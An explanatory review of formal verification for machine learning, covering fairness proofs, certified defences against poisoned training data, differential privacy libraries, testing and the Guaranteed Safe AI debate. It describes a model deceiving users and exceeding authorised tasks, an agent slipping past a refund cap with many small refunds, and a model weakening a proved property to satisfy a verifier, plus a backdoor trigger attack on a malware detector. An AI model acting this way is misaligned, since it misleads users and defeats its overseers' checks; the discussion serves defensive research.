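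In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a monitoring tool for high-stakes decisions such as lending and hiring. They added conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a minority applicant is hired, to an existing language for writing monitors. They argue that earlier tools had serious shortcomings for the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires.

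### Conflicting definitions and a narrow idea of justice

Neither a proof nor a monitor can settle which definition of fairness to use, and reasonable definitions can conflict. Suppose a tool flags people who are likely to reoffend. In each of two groups of 100 people, it flags 80 per cent of those who go on to reoffend, and 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the tool correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 10 of the other 50, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. If 20 people in the second group reoffend, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, a rate of 5 per cent. The tool treats the groups equally by the first two measures, but people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

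Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general result of this kind for risk scores. No scoring method can meet three requirements at once unless the groups have equal underlying rates or the predictions are perfect. The first requirement, calibration, is that a given score mean the same risk in every group. The other two are that the average score be the same in every group among people who eventually have the predicted outcome, and also among those who don't. Albarghouthi lists their paper in the references of *Fairness*, a 2018 overview of this research.

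FairSquare can accept many definitions of fairness, so an auditor could use it to show which ones a program meets. This partly answers the objection by making the trade-off visible, but someone still has to choose a definition. Whether even the simple hiring repair counts as an improvement depends on that choice. Accepting ranks 11 to 15 adds 19.1 percentage points to both groups' hiring rates. This improves the ratio of the rates from 0.72 to 0.83, but the difference between them stays at 8.8 points, so the repair does not improve fairness under a definition based on differences.

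In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to the whole approach, arguing that fairness is too narrow a stand-in for justice. His main example is COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that its false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if that disparity disappeared. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would remain controversial, and defendants might still have no good way to challenge their scores.

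Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A program that hired by coin toss would have a group fairness ratio of 1, so FairSquare's property cannot rule out arbitrary decisions.

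This objection is a good argument against treating a proof of fairness as sufficient, though Albarghouthi's disclaimers do not suggest that he does. It is a weaker argument against using FairSquare to find discrimination. Narayanan considers fairness metrics useful as diagnostics, though not as constraints to satisfy, and he credits public pressure over bias with some improvements, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a biased résumé screener. A proof that a program is unfair fits that diagnostic role well, but a proof of fairness is easier to misuse, because a vendor can advertise it while avoiding questions about whether the product works.

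### Unreliable data and arbitrary decisions

FairSquare's benchmark programs and population models came from the same income dataset, so errors in those records, which FairSquare did not examine, could affect both. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) later studied, in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, how a prediction might change if the training data had been slightly different. An analyst defines a set of plausible datasets. For example, if discrimination may have lowered women's recorded salaries by up to $10,000, the set includes every dataset that raises some or all of those salaries by up to that amount. A prediction is robust if training on any dataset in the set would give the same answer, or one within a chosen margin.

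Checking every dataset is impractical for most kinds of model. But in the linear models studied, each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights do not depend on the labels. Suppose the labels are 1 for a high income and −1 for a low one, and a person's weighted sum is 0.10, above the cut-off of 0. Changing one label with weight 0.06 from 1 to −1 lowers the sum by 0.12, to −0.02, and reverses the prediction. The method finds the worst case exactly by changing the labels with the largest effects first, up to the permitted number.

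With 1 per cent of labels open to change, 49.3 per cent of income predictions for people in Wisconsin and 38.7 per cent of mortgage approval predictions were not robust. With 0.1 per cent open to change, the figures were 8.9 and 6.1 per cent. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall on exactly the labels that matter most to a particular person's prediction, so random errors would reverse far fewer predictions. The remaining predictions come with a guarantee that no errors of the permitted kind and number could reverse them.

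The choice of plausible datasets again affected the result. When any 12 per cent of income labels could change, no prediction was robust. When only Black people's low-income labels could change, over 95 per cent of predictions were robust, mainly because Black people made up less than 2 per cent of the data. When only white people's high-income labels could change, over 60 per cent were robust. The result therefore depends on whether one assumes that Black people are underpaid or that white people are overpaid. Meyer and colleagues say that any such choice is a value judgement, which they would make with experts on the subject.

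Arbitrary decisions can also arise when the data are correct, because two equally accurate models may disagree about the same person. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024; published 2025), which Albarghouthi co-authored, examines what the public thinks of this, using responses from 358 US adults. Each participant considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, selecting people for tax audits or upgrading airline seats. Participants rated the fairness of a model, learned that a second, equally good model sometimes disagreed with it, and rated the first model again. They then chose between pairs of methods for settling the disagreements.

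Learning about the second model did not significantly change the average fairness rating, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. In an exploratory analysis, ratings of the model's outcomes fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose by 0.13. Participants had much stronger views on what to do when the models disagreed. They chose a human expert in 79.5 per cent of the comparisons that offered one, and a random choice in only 27.9 per cent, although some philosophers consider randomisation the fairest solution. They also tended to reject the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the other.

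The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants might have rated them differently if they had learned that the models disagreed about their own case. The preference for a human expert would also be hard to satisfy. At a label error rate of 1 per cent, an employer who sent every non-robust prediction in the Wisconsin income data to a person would be asking that person to decide almost half the cases. Meyer and colleagues suggest first combining several models to reduce disagreements, then asking a human expert to decide the cases that remain. They have not yet tested whether people would consider this fair.

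## Training data, whole systems and the comparison with testing

A trained network or a hiring rule is usually one part of a larger system. In the last chapter of his textbook, Albarghouthi describes a self-driving car whose network receives video from several cameras and decides how to steer, accelerate and brake. The video passes through layers of encoding before it reaches the network, and the network's decisions pass through actuators that have their own control software and sensors. Any serious claim about the car requires analysing all these parts together. That makes the problem of scale worse, and different parts may need different proof methods.

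### Proving that a car stays in its lane

The car also acts many times a second, and each action changes what its cameras see next. A proof that covers the first 1,000 steps doesn't show that the car is safe at step 1,001. Albarghouthi therefore says that such systems need an inductive proof, which shows that the car starts in a safe state and that every safe state leads to another safe state.

Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. At each step the controller corrects a fifth of this offset, while wind pushes the car up to 0.1 metres either way. The size of the new offset is at most 0.8|x| + 0.1. If the car is within 1 metre of the centre, it will be within 0.9 metres after the next step, so it will stay within 1 metre forever.

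If the camera can misjudge the offset by up to e metres, the controller corrects a fifth of the misjudged offset, which can add as much as 0.2e metres to the new offset. The proof still works when e is 0.5, because the bound is then exactly 1 metre, but it fails for any larger error. It also fails in stronger wind, since with a perfect camera and gusts of 0.3 metres, the car could eventually drift almost 1.5 metres from the centre. The controller is the same in all these cases, so analysing the controller alone could not distinguish between them.

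An engineer has to find realistic limits for the wind and the camera error. Albarghouthi warns that real physics may be messier than textbook formulas, and that other drivers are hard to predict. Some networks also keep learning by trial and error while in use, so a proof would have to cover their mistakes along the way. The camera may be the hardest part, because setting a limit on its error for every possible scene would require a definition of what the camera should see, and no such definition exists for photographs.

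### Certificates against poisoned training data

Most verification research starts with a finished network and ignores how it was trained. Albarghouthi illustrates the danger with a malware detector. An attacker adds a harmless line, such as print("LOL"), to some of the safe programs in its training data. The network learns to associate that line with safety, so the attacker can then get malware past it by adding the same line. Data poisoning includes backdoor attacks like this one, in which the attacker changes both the training data and the input, and trigger-less attacks, in which the attacker changes only the training data.

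In *BagFlip* (2022), Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni developed a defence that can certify predictions against both kinds of attack. They assume the attacker can alter a limited number of training examples, and a limited number of features, such as pixels, in each one. In some versions the attacker can also change labels. A backdoor attacker can also alter a limited number of features in the input. Certifying a prediction means proving that it is the same as it would have been without the attack. Checking every possible training set is infeasible, because an attacker who can alter 10 examples out of 1,000 can produce more than 10³⁰ different training sets.

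BagFlip builds on randomized smoothing, a technique that researchers first used against attacks on finished networks. Instead of classifying an image once, the user adds random noise to it many times, classifies each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. A small change to the image cannot shift the vote much, because the original and the altered image produce mostly the same noisy copies. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets a share p of the vote. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

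σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the safe distance is about 1.16.

The user cannot try every possible pattern of noise, so they have to estimate p from a sample. Albarghouthi describes the guarantee as showing that the network is "robust with a high probability". It is uncertain because an unlucky sample could make p look higher than it is. A cleverer attack within the safe distance would not improve the attacker's chances. The guarantee covers only the voting procedure, so the original network may still be fragile when used alone.

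BagFlip applies the voting method to training. It draws a random "bag" of training examples, randomly changes some of their features, and trains a model on the result. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times and combined the models' predictions by vote.

Drawing bags gives some protection even without noise. Suppose an attacker has altered 0.5 per cent of the training set, and each bag contains 100 examples. About 61 per cent of the bags will contain no altered examples. Even if the attacker controls the models trained on the other 39 per cent, a label that would otherwise have won 90 per cent of the vote still has a majority. This argument no longer holds when the attacker alters about 0.7 per cent of the training set, because more than half of the bags then contain an altered example.

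Noise helps when each alteration is small. If every pixel is black or white and BagFlip flips each one with a probability of 20 per cent, it will sometimes undo the attacker's change and sometimes make the same change to a clean image. The attacker therefore no longer fully controls a bag that contains an altered image.

The table shows certified accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, against a trigger-less attacker who can change one pixel in each altered image. The certificates hold with 99.9 per cent confidence.

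| Training images altered | Bags only | Bags and noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.54% | 90.72% |
| 0.5% | 66.84% | 73.94% |
| 1% | 0% | 46.20% |
| 2% | 0% | 24.23% |
| 2.5% | 0% | 5.07% |

The noise lowers ordinary accuracy by almost four percentage points, but it produces certificates at attack sizes where bags alone give none. It is a poor choice if the attacker can redraw images completely. With 0.53 per cent of the images redrawn, bags alone certify 61.46 per cent of predictions, compared with 39.21 per cent when noise is added.

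Backdoors are much harder to defend against. A noisier version of BagFlip certified 91.9 per cent of predictions on the easy task of telling zeros from ones, with 3 per cent of the training images altered. It also certified some predictions on Contagio, a malware dataset, but almost none on EMBER, a more complex malware dataset, or on the full set of CIFAR-10 photographs. The attack in the textbook therefore remains largely unsolved for realistic malware detectors. Training the 1,000 digit models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and the user must train a new set after a fixed number of predictions. Few developers could afford to train large language models this way.

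In *Certifying Robustness*, an invited talk at a 2023 workshop of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Albarghouthi and Zhang presented methods that certify training together with inference, the use of a trained model on new inputs. The guarantee then covers more than the finished network, as urged in the textbook, but it does not cover cameras or actuators. Another gap is that BagFlip assumes a fixed training set. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) addresses models that learn from a stream of data while the attacker adapts.

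### Privacy, where the property has a definition

Differential privacy is a more favourable case for proof, because researchers have agreed on precise definitions of it. Suppose a hospital wants to publish the number of patients who have a genetic mutation, without revealing whether any particular patient has it. It can add random noise to the count. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases t and t′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

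Pr[M(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(t′) ∈ S]

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one patient can make a result at most 10.5 per cent more likely. The hospital can achieve this by adding discrete Laplace noise to the count, where each whole number z is drawn with probability proportional to e^(−|z|/10). One patient changes the count by at most 1, so the exponent changes by at most 0.1, and the probability of any published result changes by a factor of at most e^0.1.

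Programmers have often made mistakes in adding the noise that differential privacy requires. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic, for example, has caused serious privacy breaches. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) presents SampCert, a verified library that Albarghouthi helped write at Amazon. The team used Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, and wrote more than 12,000 lines of proof. They proved that their programs produce exactly the discrete Laplace and Gaussian distributions, and that adding this noise gives the stated level of privacy. These are proofs of functional correctness, which Albarghouthi considers unrealistic for a program that recognises cats.

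The proof assumes that the operating system supplies truly random bytes. Running the programs from Lean also requires 57 lines of unverified C++. Amazon Web Services instead translated the noise generators into Python by way of Dafny, another verification language, so its version depends on those translations being correct. It has deployed only the noise generators, and its database queries still run on older code. According to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, the product that uses SampCert is AWS Clean Rooms. The proofs do not rule out timing leaks, where an attacker learns something from how long a program takes to run. De Medeiros and colleagues hope to cover these later.

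The proofs also made the code faster. SampCert includes two methods of generating Laplace noise, each faster for some settings. Because both provably produce the same distribution, the program can switch between them without weakening privacy.

Even here, somebody has to choose the property. De Medeiros and colleagues say the core challenge of working with the theory is deciding which notion of privacy to use. One looser definition allows the guarantee to fail with a small probability δ, so a program that published the whole database with that probability would still satisfy it. The hospital also has to choose ε and decide what counts as one record. If each row counts as a record, the factor of 1.105 becomes about 2.7 for a patient who appears in ten rows.

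### What testing adds

Albarghouthi does not appear to have published a comparison of verification with red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model) or with other evaluations of language models. The comparison here is inferred from his work and other sources.

SampCert's proofs cover every database and every possible result. Testing could not do this, because a flaw that affects one result in a billion would probably escape millions of trials. Tests still provide useful statistical evidence. If 3,000 randomly chosen conversations with a chatbot contain no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. But a service that handles 100 million conversations a day could still have almost 100,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers do not choose their prompts at random. Amazon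 Science's *How catastrophic is your LLM?* warns that prompts written by experts cannot cover the full range of outcomes, and introduces C3LLM, an open-source framework for more systematic tests.

The great advantage of testing is that it can reveal a failure nobody has defined. Suppose alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, show that a new model deceives users and has trouble staying within authorised tasks. Local robustness does not describe either problem. A model that told the same lie however a user phrased the question would still be robust. A tester can recognise a lie without a definition of deception, but proving that a model never deceives would require one that covers every possible conversation.

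A test can also suggest what to prove next. *Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, a 2026 talk, argues that attacks are good at finding violations but do not settle which properties a system should have, so formal methods are a natural complement. One promising property to prove is that a system stays within its authorised tasks, because developers can put a checker between the model and its tools and verify the checker. Computer Weekly reports that Amazon uses Lean to prove that the policy language that keeps AI agents within set limits in one of its products is correct. Developers then don't need to prove anything about the model, but they can still choose the limits badly. For example, a rule that caps each refund at $500 would not stop an agent from issuing a thousand refunds of $499.

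Testing can also check that running software matches the verified version. The team behind Cedar runs about 100 million random tests every night to compare its production code with a model written in Lean, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference for software developers.

Albarghouthi's recent work on language models relies on testing. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), which he co-authored, uses the word "verification" for checks on AI-written code that fall well short of proof. Running a full set of tests is accurate but slow. Ranking the candidate programs with a neural network was 8.6 times faster but missed some bugs, particularly small syntax errors. A quick check that removes faulty programs before the ranking recovers some of the lost accuracy.

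He also co-authored *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which tests how AI agents perform when they must repeatedly extend their own code. No agent completed any of the 36 problems from start to finish, and the best passed only 14.8 per cent of the 196 intermediate checkpoints. The agents' code became more repetitive, and its complexity more concentrated in a few places. Better instructions improved the initial code but did not stop the decline. These results date from March 2026, and newer agents may do better. Good design is another quality without a formal definition, so the benchmark relies on imperfect measures of it.

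### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

David Dalrymple and his co-authors argue for far more ambitious guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a world model, which describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier, which has to show that the system meets the specification within the world model. In the lane example, the world model includes the limit on the wind, the specification is to stay within 1 metre of the centre, and the arithmetic serves as the verifier.

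Their best argument is that, above some level of risk, developers should have to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. Society already holds critical infrastructure to strict safety standards, and AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. This is a strong reason to demand evidence, but it does not show that a proof is available.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that it is. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about the world would be hard to get. He therefore urges extreme scepticism about claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because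 developers would still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

The lane example partly answers Hatfield-Dodds. The proof reduces a claim about every future moment to a limit on the wind and a limit on the camera error, and engineers can investigate both. This is progress, even though the limits might be wrong. His objection is much stronger for a general-purpose chatbot, where nobody knows which few quantities engineers would have to measure.

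*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal and treats Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds as its two most substantive critics. Defenders can point out that the proposal does not require certainty, since a verifier may instead calculate an upper limit on the probability of harm. This helps with uncertainty that the model includes, such as variable wind, but not if the model omits something important.

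Some supporters have since chosen more modest aims. The newsletter "Progress in GSAI" dropped that name in late 2025. Its writer explained in *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* (2025) that the word "guarantee" does not suggest "swiss cheese", the safety engineer's term for using several imperfect layers of defence to cover each other's gaps. The writer still liked the original proposal but saw more value in relatively easy and uncontroversial work on AI security.

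Albarghouthi's textbook predates this debate and supports parts of both sides. He calls it imperative to verify networks in sensitive settings such as autonomous cars, which fits the proposal. He also gives some of the critics' main reasons for doubt, including that physics is messy and the right property is hard to find, but he treats these as research problems. The guarantees he has helped to prove cover narrow properties, such as a hiring ratio or the distribution of some random noise, so in practice his work is closer to the newsletter's revised aims than to the original proposal.

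### Proofs written by AI

AI systems now write many machine-checked proofs, which makes proving much less work. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes a model trained on feedback from program verifiers. Its success rate at generating verified code rose from 66.1 to 93.5 per cent on the DafnyBench benchmark and from 56.3 to 100 per cent on SWE-Proof. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI* (All Things Distributed, 2026), Amazon's Byron Cook credits language models with making powerful but difficult proof tools "vastly easier to use". Kleppmann, in *Prediction* (2025), expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Easier proving could help Amazon verify the database queries that SampCert's deployment left out.

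The benefit for specification is less clear. AI for Formal Methods, a research group at Loyola University Chicago, asked 30 language models to turn plain descriptions into specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems should behave. At best, 26.6 per cent of the results were syntactically correct and 8.6 per cent had the right meaning. Newer models may do much better, since this is a translation task and researchers can check the answers. Models could also help a domain expert by proposing properties and finding cases where those properties give absurd results. But the expert would still have to decide which results are absurd, and a property like honesty has no reference answer to train against.

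Making proofs easier to produce also creates a new risk, because a model that has to satisfy a verifier can weaken the property until it is simple to prove. The training method in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* includes an integrity audit that can overrule the verifier.
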